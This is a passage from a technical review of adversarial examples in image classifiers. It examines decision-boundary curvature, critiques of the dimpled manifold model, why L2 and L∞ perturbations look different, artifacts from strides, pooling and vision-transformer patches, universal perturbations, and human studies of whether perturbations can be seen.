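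| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Paiton and colleagues also searched for the boundary between these directions, along 100 random mixtures of them for each subspace. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, with most of the growth in the first few. A second, larger architecture gave similar results. They conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated pockets nor the result of sharp spikes in the boundary.

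The measured distances to the boundary are probably somewhat too small. Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points that were valid images, and distant points are more likely to fall outside the valid range. At worst, this left about 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. On MNIST, where most pixels are already close to black or white, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

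A boundary that is close in so many directions fits the general idea of clinging, but not the simplest version of it. If the boundary between two classes is flat, the shortest perturbation is perpendicular to it, so every direction at right angles to that perturbation runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. A shallow dimple fits only slightly better, because a second perturbation at right angles to the first has to run along the sheet to the dimple's edge. In the earlier example, that makes it 25 times as long as the first.

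Having more than two classes partly explains how an image can have many perpendicular adversarial directions. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the boundaries between different pairs of classes have roughly perpendicular "up" directions. With ten classes, each image has nine other classes it could be moved to, so flat boundaries would give at most nine perpendicular directions. Among 50 directions, at least six must lead to the same class, so the boundary with that class must bend or consist of several pieces.

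The result is easier to picture as a boundary that surrounds the manifold on many sides, like the wall of a narrow tube. This picture is closer to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's account, in which each additional perpendicular direction is another in which the boundary can come close to the manifold. It may also explain why Mądry's attacks found nearly perpendicular perturbations when they started from different points around the same image.

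Success in a large random subspace would be much weaker evidence of bending, because such a subspace almost always contains some component of the one direction perpendicular to the boundary. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that when attacks can change only $m$ randomly chosen values out of $n$, their success follows a formula that a simple linear model also gives. For the L2 norm, the formula agrees with the $\sqrt{n/m}$ rule given earlier. Paiton's search, by contrast, removes each direction after finding it.

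### Which way a dimple curves

Measuring the boundary's curvature tests for dimples more directly. At any point, the boundary can bend in $n-1$ perpendicular directions, and the principal curvatures measure how much it bends in each. The size of each curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in that direction.

Sun (2026) notes in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* that researchers usually measure the curvature of the loss or the scores, rather than that of the decision boundary, because it is easier to calculate. In networks with ReLU neurons, the boundary consists of flat pieces. As *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out, the curvature of such a boundary is zero or undefined everywhere, so any measured value is an approximation. Paiton and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring the boundary itself in networks with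 smooth activation functions, using 50 test images and ten directions per image.

They call a curvature positive when the boundary bows inward towards the image, which could mean either that its middle bulges towards the image or that its sides curl round the image. They say they follow the convention of earlier work by Moosavi-Dezfooli. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), positive curvature makes the boundary easier to reach with a sideways step, so the sides must curl round the image.

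A remark by Paiton and colleagues supports this reading. They note that at the boundary point closest to an image, curvature can be positive only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the image. This limit applies to a boundary that curves around the image, because a smaller radius would bring another boundary point closer, but not to one that bulges towards the image.

A dimple therefore has positive curvature. The boundary passes under a red example and rises on both sides of it, like a bowl. In the example with points 5 apart and dimples 0.1 deep, the curvature at the bottom is

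$$0.1\left(\frac{\pi}{5}\right)^2 \approx 0.04,$$

which corresponds to a radius of about 25.

For ordinary networks, however, the average curvature near test images tended to be negative. Taken at face value, this means the boundary bulges towards the images on average, which is the opposite of a dimple. Paiton and colleagues do not make this comparison themselves, as they do not mention the dimpled manifold model.

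The sign of the measured curvature is in some doubt. Their derivation describes the boundary as a height above a flat base and measures its bending relative to the height axis. Swapping the two classes leaves the formula's result unchanged, although they state that the swap should reverse the sign. The sign depends on whether the height axis points towards the image or away from it, which the derivation does not specify. Their test on spheres of known curvature does not settle this, because they state the correct answer only up to a sign.

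The distances they measured also fit better with a boundary that curls round the image. If the boundary bulged towards the image along each of 50 perpendicular directions, it should be much further away in the directions between them. They found this pattern in some cases, but more often the distance increased smoothly.

### Flatter boundaries after adversarial training

The size of the curvatures doesn't depend on their sign. Adversarial training made the boundary much flatter both near test images and between pairs of them, and the change was larger near the images. Shamir and colleagues expect the opposite, since they hold that adversarial training deepens the dimples and makes the boundary turn more sharply. If dimples become eight times as deep at the same width, their curvature also increases eightfold, from 0.04 to about 0.32.

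An average over thousands of directions could hide this change. With the 128 manifold dimensions that Shamir and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a dimple bends in at most 128 directions, and the model doesn't specify the curvature in the other 2,943. If the curvature averages 0.04 in the first group and −0.0017 in the second, the overall average is about zero. Even the increase from 0.04 to 0.32 would leave the overall average unchanged if the average curvature in the second group fell by 0.012.

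But Paiton and colleagues also plotted the individual curvatures, and the adversarially trained network's profile was flatter there too. Sharper dimples should appear in such a plot as a group of 128 unusually large positive values, so the flatter profile is stronger evidence against them than the average is.

The greater distance between the image and the boundary may itself explain part of the flattening. At the closest boundary point, positive curvature can be at most 1 divided by this distance. The typical distance along the first direction is about 0.1 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one, so the largest possible positive curvature drops from about 10 to between 1 and 2. This limit is still far above 0.32, so it allows deeper dimples, but it can also exclude strong curvature unrelated to them.

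The dimples could also widen as they deepen. To keep a curvature of 0.04 at eight times the depth, a dimple would have to be about 2.8 times as wide. It would then cover some examples of the other class, which would fit the lower accuracy of adversarially trained networks. However, the boundary's turns would no longer be sharper.

Paiton and colleagues' formula could settle the question because it can calculate the boundary's curvature within any chosen subspace. They found that the boundary was much more curved in subspaces spanned by their adversarial directions than in random ones. Applying the formula to the tangent directions of an estimated image manifold, before and after adversarial training, would measure the dimples directly.

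### Which directions are curved

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. They extracted 200 shared directions from the most curved directions around 100 training images. The boundary was also unusually curved along the leading shared directions near images they had not used to find them.

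This pattern of a few curved directions and many flat ones resembles a dimpled sheet. But strong curvature does not require training. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) found that in random networks, some of the boundary's principal curvatures grow exponentially with depth. The pattern supports the model only if the curved directions run along the image manifold, because a dimple has to rise again on the way to examples of the other class.

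Fawzi and colleagues project several kinds of vector onto the subspace spanned by the 200 shared directions and report the fraction of each vector's length that remains. Squaring that fraction gives the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the subspace.

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 6% | 6% |
| Difference between two images | 1% | 1% |
| Small shift of an image | 5% | 6% |
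| Adversarial perturbation | 41% | 36% |

Differences between images lie almost entirely outside the subspace and overlap with it much less than expected by chance. Small shifts of an image, which are clearly on-manifold changes, overlap with it at close to the chance level. The strongest shared curvature therefore does not come from dimples between images, but shallow dimples could still exist among the weaker curvatures that Fawzi and colleagues left out.

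Adversarial perturbations, by contrast, lie in this subspace far more than expected by chance. The shortest perturbation of any one image is perpendicular to the boundary where it meets it, and therefore to every direction in which the boundary bends there. The overlap must therefore arise because the boundary bends near some images in the directions of other images' shortest perturbations.

Paiton and colleagues doubt two earlier curvature formulas, which gave wrong values in their tests on spheres. The first formula's errors are exactly what one extra zero among the $n$ curvatures would produce, and one zero among 3,072 values hardly matters. The second, as printed by Fawzi and colleagues, omits a normalisation and gives badly wrong values if applied as written. They probably included the normalisation in their calculation, since the subspace they found also predicts where noise does the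 most damage. Noise inside the subspace changed LeNet's answers much more often than noise of the same size outside it.

The shared directions also help to explain universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues considered images that all lie at distance 1 from the boundary. If the boundary is locally flat and its perpendicular directions lie in a common subspace of $m$ dimensions, their theorem guarantees a universal perturbation with a length of order $\sqrt m$. If the boundary instead curls round the images with curvature $\kappa$ in most directions of such a subspace, the length is only about

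$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}.$$

Ignoring constants, this is about 1.6 for $m = 100$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, compared with 10 for the flat boundary. They report that trained networks do have shared directions with positive curvature.

Fawzi and colleagues also displayed the shared directions as images. The directions along which the decision boundary curved most looked like Gabor filters, which are small patches of parallel stripes that fade out at the edges. These patterns are largely perpendicular to the differences between photographs, but they do not look like noise.

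## How the choice of attack changes what a perturbation looks like

Two attacks on the same network and photograph can produce perturbations that look very different. Under an L∞ limit, the perturbation usually resembles static of even strength across the picture. Under an L2 limit, it often forms a halo around the object. The network, its decision boundary and the image manifold are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how each attack turns the gradient into a perturbation.

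### Five pixels under two attacks

This example uses a row of five pixels that crosses the edge of an object. The loss depends strongly on pixels 3 and 4, which lie on the edge, and very weakly on the other three, which are background. The table gives the slope of the loss at each pixel and the perturbations that an L2 step and a sign step make from these slopes, both scaled to a length of 1.

| Pixel | Slope | L2 step | Sign step |
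|---|---|---|---|
| 1, background | −0.1 | −0.02 | −0.45 |
| 2, background | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 3, edge | 4 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 4, edge | −2 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 5, background | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

Background pixels account for 0.3% of the L2 perturbation's squared length and 60% of the sign perturbation's. When magnified, the L2 perturbation appears as a mark on the edge of the object, while the sign perturbation appears as five equally strong marks.

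At this length, the L2 step raises the loss by about 4.5 and the sign step by 2.9. If the limit is instead a change of 0.45 per pixel, the sign step still raises the loss by 2.9, but the rescaled gradient raises it by only 2.2. Shamir and colleagues write that a gradient with L∞ normalisation is no longer the optimal direction, which is true under an L2 limit but not under an L∞ limit.

The angle $\theta$ between a gradient $g$ and its sign pattern depends on how unevenly the slopes are distributed:

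$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2}.$$

In the five-pixel example the angle is 50 degrees. For a gradient of Gaussian noise, it is about 37 degrees. If a tenth of the pixels have equally strong slopes and the rest have almost none, it is 72 degrees, and 90% of the perturbation's squared length lies on pixels that hardly affect the answer.

PGD weakens the effect a little. A pixel whose slope keeps changing sign moves back and forth between steps and may end up only slightly changed, while a pixel whose slope keeps the same sign reaches the limit.

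### Static, halos and the geometry

Shamir and colleagues give the same explanation in the appendix where they concede that L2 perturbations look less random. They point out that the largest slopes lie on and around the object, especially near its edges, and that the sign step raises the small slopes in the background to the same size. Their examples of halos are an L2 perturbation from Szegedy's 2013 paper and one they made with PGD on an ImageNet picture.

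This explanation relies only on the gradient and the arithmetic of the attack, so it would work equally well if the decision boundary were perpendicular to the image manifold. In the main text, Shamir and colleagues instead explain the static by the perturbation being perpendicular to the manifold. But the dimpled manifold model describes the shortest path to the boundary, which is the L2 perturbation, and that perturbation has the halo. The sign step produces even static by turning the perturbation away from that path.

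The halo is also evidence against the assumption that the perturbation's direction is random among those perpendicular to the manifold. If it were random, changes would be equally strong in the background, and the choice of norm would make little difference. A halo can still be perpendicular to the manifold. When Shamir and colleagues restricted attacks on CIFAR-10 to off-manifold directions, the perturbations were faint noise concentrated around the object. Halos are therefore consistent with the model, but it doesn't explain why the slope across the manifold should be steeper at the object.

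The sign step explains why the static has even strength, but not why neighbouring pixels so often have opposite signs. For example, Tanay and Griffin's classifier separates images whose right half is black from images whose right half is white. Its slopes all have the same sign on the right half, so the sign step would brighten or darken that half uniformly. On the left half, which the classifier learned to ignore, the step would amplify any small remaining slopes into full-strength static. So where an L∞ perturbation looks like static on the object too, the signs of the slopes must already vary from pixel to pixel.

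Taking signs does add some fine detail, because it replaces gradual changes with jumps. For example, it turns a smooth wave into a square wave, and 19% of the square wave's squared length belongs to faster waves. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) compared the steepest directions for the same objective under three measures of distance. The L∞ direction had more fine detail than the L2 direction. The third measure, which rescales colours and spatial frequencies by how much they vary in natural images, gave the least. The objective was to activate parts of a network strongly, not to find adversarial examples, but the calculation is the same. An attacker who used the third measure would probably get smoother perturbations from the same network.

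### Pictures of the on-manifold and off-manifold parts

To support their account of noise, Shamir and colleagues also present magnified pictures of the split perturbations and of those from the restricted attacks.

The on-manifold changes to MNIST digits mostly make sense. To turn an 8 into a 2, the perturbation blackens parts of the strokes that close the two loops. To turn a 6 into a 0, it closes the circle; to turn a 9 into a 7, it removes the bottom of the ring; and to turn a 7 into a 9, it adds a circle at the top. On CIFAR-10, one on-manifold perturbation paints the grass beside a plane blue, which Shamir and colleagues interpret as sea because the target class is "ship". Others colour planes like birds or shorten their wings.

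The off-manifold parts are harder to interpret, but they aren't all meaningless. In an attack that turns a 1 into an 8, the on-manifold version changes the width of the line. The off-manifold version pushes the image toward having the two black holes that distinguish an 8, one near the top and one near the bottom.

Sensible on-manifold changes are not evidence for dimples in any case. The dimpled classifier $f$ and the upright wall $f_{\text{wall}}$ from the section on the model's claims have the same slope along the sheet:

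$$\nabla_u f = \nabla_u f_{\text{wall}} = -s\,\nabla h(u).$$

The on-manifold part of the gradient would therefore look the same for both. It can show that a network has learned something sensible about natural images, as any accurate network must, but it contains no information about the boundary away from the manifold.

On ImageNet, the on-manifold attacks did not noticeably change the images. In attempts to turn a white shark into a goldfish, the magnified perturbations contained a small orange cluster, a small fish-shaped patch of noise, or orange colouring on an object in the shark's jaws. Shamir and colleagues attribute this to the number of pixels. An ImageNet picture has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit and 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, so a visible change needs a much longer perturbation.

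If spread evenly, the average on-manifold perturbation would change each pixel value by about 33 steps of the 8-bit scale on MNIST, 9 on CIFAR-10 and half a step on ImageNet. Distances between pictures also grow with the number of pixels. The perturbation covered about a third of the typical distance between two pictures on MNIST, a tenth on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on ImageNet.

It is unclear why such a short on-manifold step changes the network's answer on ImageNet. If the estimated manifold is accurate, the decision boundary crosses it very close to a picture that is obviously a shark, and the step is an ordinary classification error of the kind that Stutz and colleagues described. If the estimate is inaccurate, which the large reconstruction errors make likely, the attack did not stay on the manifold. Neither case fits the expectation that an attacker confined to the manifold has to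 make large, meaningful changes.

### Would projected noise look just as meaningful?

Any vector projected onto an autoencoder's tangent space becomes a mixture of changes that the decoder can make to a picture. If the result looks like an image, that may therefore be due to the autoencoder rather than the classifier. Olah and colleagues likewise warn that when researchers use a generative model to visualise what a network responds to, it can be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network and which from the generative model.

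The obvious control is to project random noise onto the same tangent space and magnify it in the same way. Shamir and colleagues show no such pictures, but Bordt and colleagues drew random vectors from the 10-dimensional tangent space of their MNIST images of handwritten digits. These vectors also looked structured, but the structure had no particular connection with the parts of the digit that matter for its class.

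Thirty students also compared the on-manifold and perpendicular parts of each explanation of a classifier's answer and judged which looked more structured. They chose the on-manifold part in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the perpendicular part. The study did not include random vectors from the tangent space, so it cannot show how much of the structure comes from the classifier and how much from the autoencoder.

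A decoder's design may favour smooth pictures even before training. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (Heckel and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) describes adjusting the weights of untrained image generators until the output matched a given picture. Generators that enlarge their internal images with fixed smoothing filters matched natural images in far fewer steps than they needed to match noise.

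For a two-layer version, they proved that each step multiplies the remaining error in the $i$-th wave pattern by about $1-\eta\sigma_i^2$. Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\sigma_i$ is usually much larger for slow waves than for fast ones. The 2025 review *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems* describes $\sigma_i^2$ as shrinking geometrically from one wave to the next.

These results concern changes to a generator's weights, whereas a tangent space comes from changes to the code. They are still relevant because both kinds of change pass through the same enlarging layers, which are also present in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet decoders that Shamir and colleagues used. However, those decoders also have trained filters that can add detail, and Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found a much weaker bias toward natural images in generators with trainable filters. Training on photographs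 probably restores some of that bias. *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation* (2022) argues that decoders trained on natural images are less likely to learn fine detail because slow waves dominate those images.

As a rough illustration, suppose the 128-dimensional tangent space for CIFAR-10 consisted of the lowest-frequency waves in each colour channel. That gives about 43 waves per channel, or between six and seven along each side of the image, so the finest detail would be about five pixels wide. Random noise projected onto this space would become soft coloured blobs. Someone who knew the target was "ship" could easily see a blue blob on grass as water.

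The blue grass may have another explanation in the autoencoder's training pictures. These were only of planes and cars, so none showed a ship at sea. But many pictures of planes have blue sky behind them and others have grass, so replacing green with blue is a natural change within the plane class. Similarly, orange is one of the most obvious differences between the goldfish and white sharks in the ImageNet autoencoder's training pictures.

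The digits are more convincing, because the changes differ with the target. An 8 that should become a 2 loses parts of its loops, while an 8 that should become a 1 has its top loop filled in. A blind test could show viewers projected perturbations aimed at different classes, mixed with projected noise, and have them guess the target of each. If they did no better than chance, the apparent meaning would come from knowing the target. If they succeeded with real perturbations but found no consistent class in the noise, the meaning would have to come from the network's gradient.

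### Grids from strides and pooling

Part of the fine detail in gradients comes from how convolutional networks shrink an image as it passes through their layers. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter, a small window of weights, two pixels at a time, so its output has half the height and width of its input.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16 by 16 image and a 2 by 2 window with three weights of 1 and one of −1. At a stride of 2 the windows do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 at one pixel in each 2 by 2 block and 1 at the other three, which produces a regular grid. Because the operation is linear, the grid is the same for every image.

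*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that overlapping windows also produce grids. With a stride of 2 and windows 3 pixels wide, pixels along a row alternate between belonging to one window and belonging to two. In two dimensions, each pixel belongs to 1, 2 or 4 windows. If all weights were equal, some pixels would have four times the slope of their diagonal neighbours, and this grid would make up 19% of the gradient's squared length.

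The attack again determines what is visible. All slopes in the second grid have the same sign, so an L∞ attack would change every pixel equally and erase the grid, whereas an L2 attack would preserve it. The slopes in the first grid differ only in sign, so that grid would look the same under both attacks.

A more extreme case is a convolution whose window is a single pixel. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 contain such convolutions with a stride of 2, which pass the gradient back to only a quarter of their input positions. Other paths in these networks carry gradient to the remaining positions, so the final gradient is uneven but not zero at those positions.

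Max-pooling, another way to shrink an image, keeps only the largest value in each small window. During backpropagation, the whole gradient goes to that value's position and none goes to its neighbours. The position depends on the picture, so the pattern is less regular than the grid from strides. Odena and colleagues suspected that max-pooling caused the disorganised fine detail they saw alongside checkerboards.

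Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much of the gradient varies slowly across the image and how much varies quickly. In a ResNet-50, the share of fast variation jumped at each max-pooling layer between blocks. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, which rules out learned features as the cause. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling, which divides the gradient evenly within each window, greatly reduced the effect. Results for VGG16 were similar.

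Muzellec and colleagues also removed the highest frequencies from the gradient and found that the filtered gradient still predicted the network's output near an image almost as well as the full gradient. The removed frequencies can still help an attacker. Each frequency's share of an L2 attack's effect is roughly its share of the gradient's squared length, as with the on-manifold part.

These measurements suggest an explanation for noise-like gradients that does not involve the image manifold. Photographs do not contain checkerboards aligned with a network's layers, so the grids are almost entirely off-manifold, and they are present before training brings the network's decision boundary close to the data. The dimpled manifold model is consistent with such patterns but does not predict them. They also make the evidence for the model harder to interpret, because part of a convolutional network's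 off-manifold gradient would be there with any training data. Odena and colleagues suggested that the uneven slopes might make adversarial examples worse, but did not test this.

### The token grid in vision transformers

A vision transformer first cuts the picture into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. In the small transformer DeiT-S, the same linear layer turns the 768 numbers of each square into 384. The gradient within every square is therefore a mixture of the same 384 patterns, and at least half of the independent directions in image space have no effect on the network's answer. The gradient can also change abruptly at the border between two squares, since no filter in the first layer overlaps both.

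*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) tested whether the position of this grid matters to an attacker. The attacks could freely change one visible 16 by 16 patch, placed either exactly on a square (196 positions) or at a point where four squares meet (169 positions). In an ordinary DeiT-S, patches aligned with the grid raised the loss much more, although both kinds reduced accuracy to 0%. Alignment made no particular difference in ResNet-50 or in XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains convolutional layers.

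An aligned patch gives the attacker complete control over one token, while a misaligned patch covers only a quarter of each of four tokens. The experiment shows that the grid affects the network's sensitivity, but it does not measure how visible the grid is in a small perturbation of the whole picture. The dimpled manifold model does not account for the grid, because moving the grid by eight pixels would leave the photographs and their manifold unchanged.

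How recognisable a perturbation is to people may depend more on the attack algorithm than on the network's architecture. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) compared patches made for ResNet and DeiT models and concluded that this was true of them.

### Why universal perturbations have textures

In ordinary networks, perturbations show the clearest structure when one perturbation has to fool the network on many images. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, made such perturbations for a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad groups of ImageNet classes. Each one pushed images towards a chosen class. When magnified, the perturbations contained patches that resembled dog and cat heads, birds, insects, mushrooms and the outlines of cars.

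Perturbations made for single images with the same method and the same L2 limit of 6 remained incomprehensible, so the network, the norm and the size of the perturbation cannot explain the difference.

Park and colleagues then tested whether the recognisable patches cause the misclassification. They cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels from a perturbation, scaled them to the same norm, and added each separately to test images. The squares that most often produced the target class were also the easiest to recognise. The same was true of L∞ perturbations, even though the sign step changes all pixels by nearly the same magnitude, so the signs alone can preserve recognisable shapes.

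A universal attack could bring out a pattern that is too faint to see in the gradient for a single image. Suppose that 1% of each gradient's squared length comes from a pattern common to all images, and the other 99% is unrelated between images. Averaging over 256 images preserves the common pattern but divides the squared length of the rest by 256, so the common pattern makes up 72% of the average's squared length. This is only a rough calculation, because a real attack recomputes the gradients as the perturbation grows.

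The regular textures probably also arise because convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position. A universal perturbation cannot follow an object's outline, because objects appear in different places in different pictures, so it helps to repeat a pattern that activates a useful filter wherever it appears. Consistent with this, Park's universal perturbations still worked to some extent when shifted, while perturbations for single images did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. Misalignment with the grid from the network's first two downsampling layers cannot explain this failure, because all shifts were multiples of four pixels and so kept the perturbation aligned with that grid.

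*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found that the textures varied with the loss function, which defines success for the attacker. The same loss function gave very similar textures whether the attacker used photographs from ImageNet or COCO. The textures were uniform in the middle of the image and looked more like parts of objects near the border.

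The similarity between ImageNet and COCO is compatible with the dimpled manifold model, since both datasets contain ordinary photographs and may share much of their manifold. But changing the attack's loss does not change a trained network's decision boundary, so the boundary's shape alone cannot determine the perturbation's texture.

Networks trained to recognise materials and surfaces also have universal perturbations with visible patterns. *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020) ran five attacks on four models and six data sets and found flat coloured regions, strong lines and dense textures in the perturbations. In *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), perturbations aimed at "sea lion" and "shield" showed textures of those classes on four networks, but the attack is designed to control the scale of the texture, so some of the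 regularity comes from the method.

The dimpled manifold model does not explain why a perturbation resembles the target class. In its geometry, a perturbation with bird-like patches can be mostly off-manifold, but the model gives no reason for the direction that works on many images to contain birds. The randomness assumption rules such patterns out. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found shared directions that explain why universal perturbations exist, but not what they look like.

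When Park and colleagues tried their perturbations on a second ResNet-18 and on a VGG16, the recognisable, universal ones produced the target class less often than the incomprehensible ones made for single images. This suggests that recognisable patterns are not necessarily what different networks have most in common.

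## What people can see: experiments on the visibility of perturbations

Most judgements so far about whether a perturbation looks like noise or like a bird have come from researchers looking at magnified pictures. Experiments with larger groups usually show people the perturbation at its real strength, added to a photograph. In these experiments, "imperceptible" can mean that people don't notice any change to the photograph, that they see nothing recognisable in the change, or that they still give the same answer about what the photograph shows.

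Noticing a perturbation, recognising something in it and being swayed by it are separate effects, and none implies the others. Heavy grain on a photograph of a dog is easy to notice, but it contains nothing recognisable and rarely makes anyone answer "cat". A faint trace of a cat's ear could escape notice and still sway someone who has to choose between two nearly identical pictures. In the dimpled manifold model, people fail to notice perturbations because the decision boundary is close to the image. The model's explanation of why perturbations look like noise concerns whether they contain recognisable content.

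### How strong a perturbation must be before people notice it

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked participants to strengthen a perturbation with the arrow keys until they could just tell the altered picture from the original. Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each altered in ten ways, two of which were FGSM and PGD attacks on Inception V3, an ordinary network. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks.

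For the macaw, the median participant noticed the PGD perturbation at an L2 length of about 4.1, a typical change of two steps of the 8-bit scale per pixel value. The small-step attack that Shamir and colleagues ran on ImageNet needed a length of only 0.149, or about a tenth of a step. An ordinary image file couldn't store a change that small if it were spread evenly, so nobody could see it, whatever its direction. That people miss such perturbations confirms that the boundary is close to the images, but it isn't evidence about the perturbations' direction.

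Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested more kinds of attack on ImageNet photographs. Participants saw the original and the altered picture in random order, each for one second with a quarter-second blank in between, and judged whether the two were the same. The table gives the share of pairs they called different for four of the seven attacks.

| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
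|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, limits of 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2, lengths of 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Slight bending of the picture | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |

Participants also called 4% of identical pairs different, so they hardly noticed the small L∞ and L2 perturbations. These attacks targeted networks trained to resist them, so the perturbations probably had more structure than those made against ordinary networks.

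*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested whether people could see perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face from a few photographs. Twenty-six volunteers compared 30 side-by-side pairs of face photographs at each of three perturbation sizes. At the smallest, an L∞ limit of 4/255, they did no better than chance, even though viewing pictures side by side should make comparison easier.

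### Why equal size does not mean equal visibility

A norm measures how much pixel values change, but not where they change or how the changes relate to neighbouring pixels. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at 62 steps and those around the eyes at 37. At equal strength the two perturbations have the same size in every norm, so switching norms cannot remove the mismatch between size and visibility.

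Like FGSM, another of the ten perturbations moved every pixel value by the same amount, but always towards mid-grey, a smooth change that mostly lowers the contrast. In the panda photograph, participants noticed the adversarial FGSM pattern at about 4 steps and the loss of contrast only at about 9.5.

A slight loss of contrast could occur in a natural photograph, so it probably lies much closer to the image manifold than the FGSM pattern does. In this comparison, pointing away from the manifold made a perturbation easier to see. People therefore miss adversarial perturbations because they are small, not because of the off-manifold direction they have in the dimpled manifold model.

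How an attack distributes its changes also affects how visible they are, because L2 perturbations are concentrated on the object while L∞ perturbations are spread evenly. On a 224 by 224 colour image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 12. Laidlaw's participants noticed L∞ perturbations with a limit of 8/255 in 39% of pairs, and L2 perturbations of length 9.4 in 51%.

Even attacks with the same limit in the same norm can differ widely in visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, all with an L∞ limit of 16. Ten participants each saw ten images from every attack and chose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These figures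 rank the attacks by visibility but are not detection rates, because all 40 images were perturbed, even though the instructions said that half were clean.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, showed that perturbations of equal size can also differ in whether they change how people label a picture. They asked 399 people to choose one of ten labels for small pictures. Some pictures were unaltered, some were perturbed in a way meant to keep them looking like the original to people, and others were perturbed in a way meant to make them look different.

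| Size of the change | Unaltered | Meant to look similar | Meant to look different |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 length of 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ limit of 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| 4 to 5% of pixels, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |

The figures are the shares of correct answers. For the L2 comparison, Sharif and colleagues ran a gradient attack twice, changing only the starting image. One starting image had high structural similarity to the original, and the other had low similarity. Structural similarity is a score that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. For MNIST, a team member redrew the digits by hand in a photo editor until they fooled both people and the network.

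The perturbations in the L2 comparison were 20 times as long as the average one in Shamir's restricted-attack experiment on CIFAR-10, and the attacked network was robust. The result therefore gives reason for caution about norms, but it does not show that typical perturbations against ordinary networks change people's answers.

Conversely, a large change in pixel values can be hard to see. Sharif and colleagues point to rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 pictures that look almost the same as the originals, although the L2 distance between them is at least 15.8. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that recolour or retexture a photograph without a norm limit. In a test with 598 workers, each pair of original and altered pictures appeared for three seconds. Workers picked the recoloured picture as the realistic one 47.6% of the time and the retextured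 one 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the pictures apart.

*SCOOTER* (2025) used human raters to test six attacks that have no norm limit, and reports that attacks based on diffusion models were generally less noticeable than those that change colours.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, also concluded that norms do not correspond to human judgement, and collected human ratings of adversarial images to test fifteen alternatives. Laidlaw and colleagues found a good substitute, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activity on the two pictures. When computed with the network AlexNet, this distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed each attack.

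Sen and colleagues had found that such a distance failed to match what people could see. When participants could just notice a change to the macaw, the PGD perturbation had moved the last hidden layer of Inception V3 by 13.6, but scattered red dots had moved it by only 1.8. The two findings are compatible because PGD had targeted Inception V3 and therefore had a large effect on its last layer. Laidlaw and colleagues compared many layers of AlexNet, which was not the network under attack.

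### Can people guess what the network sees?

A direct way to test for recognisable content is to show people an image that fools a network and ask them to guess which label the network gave it. Zhou and Firestone (2019) did this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* with several kinds of image, including some that look like television static. People's choices reliably agreed with the network's labels.

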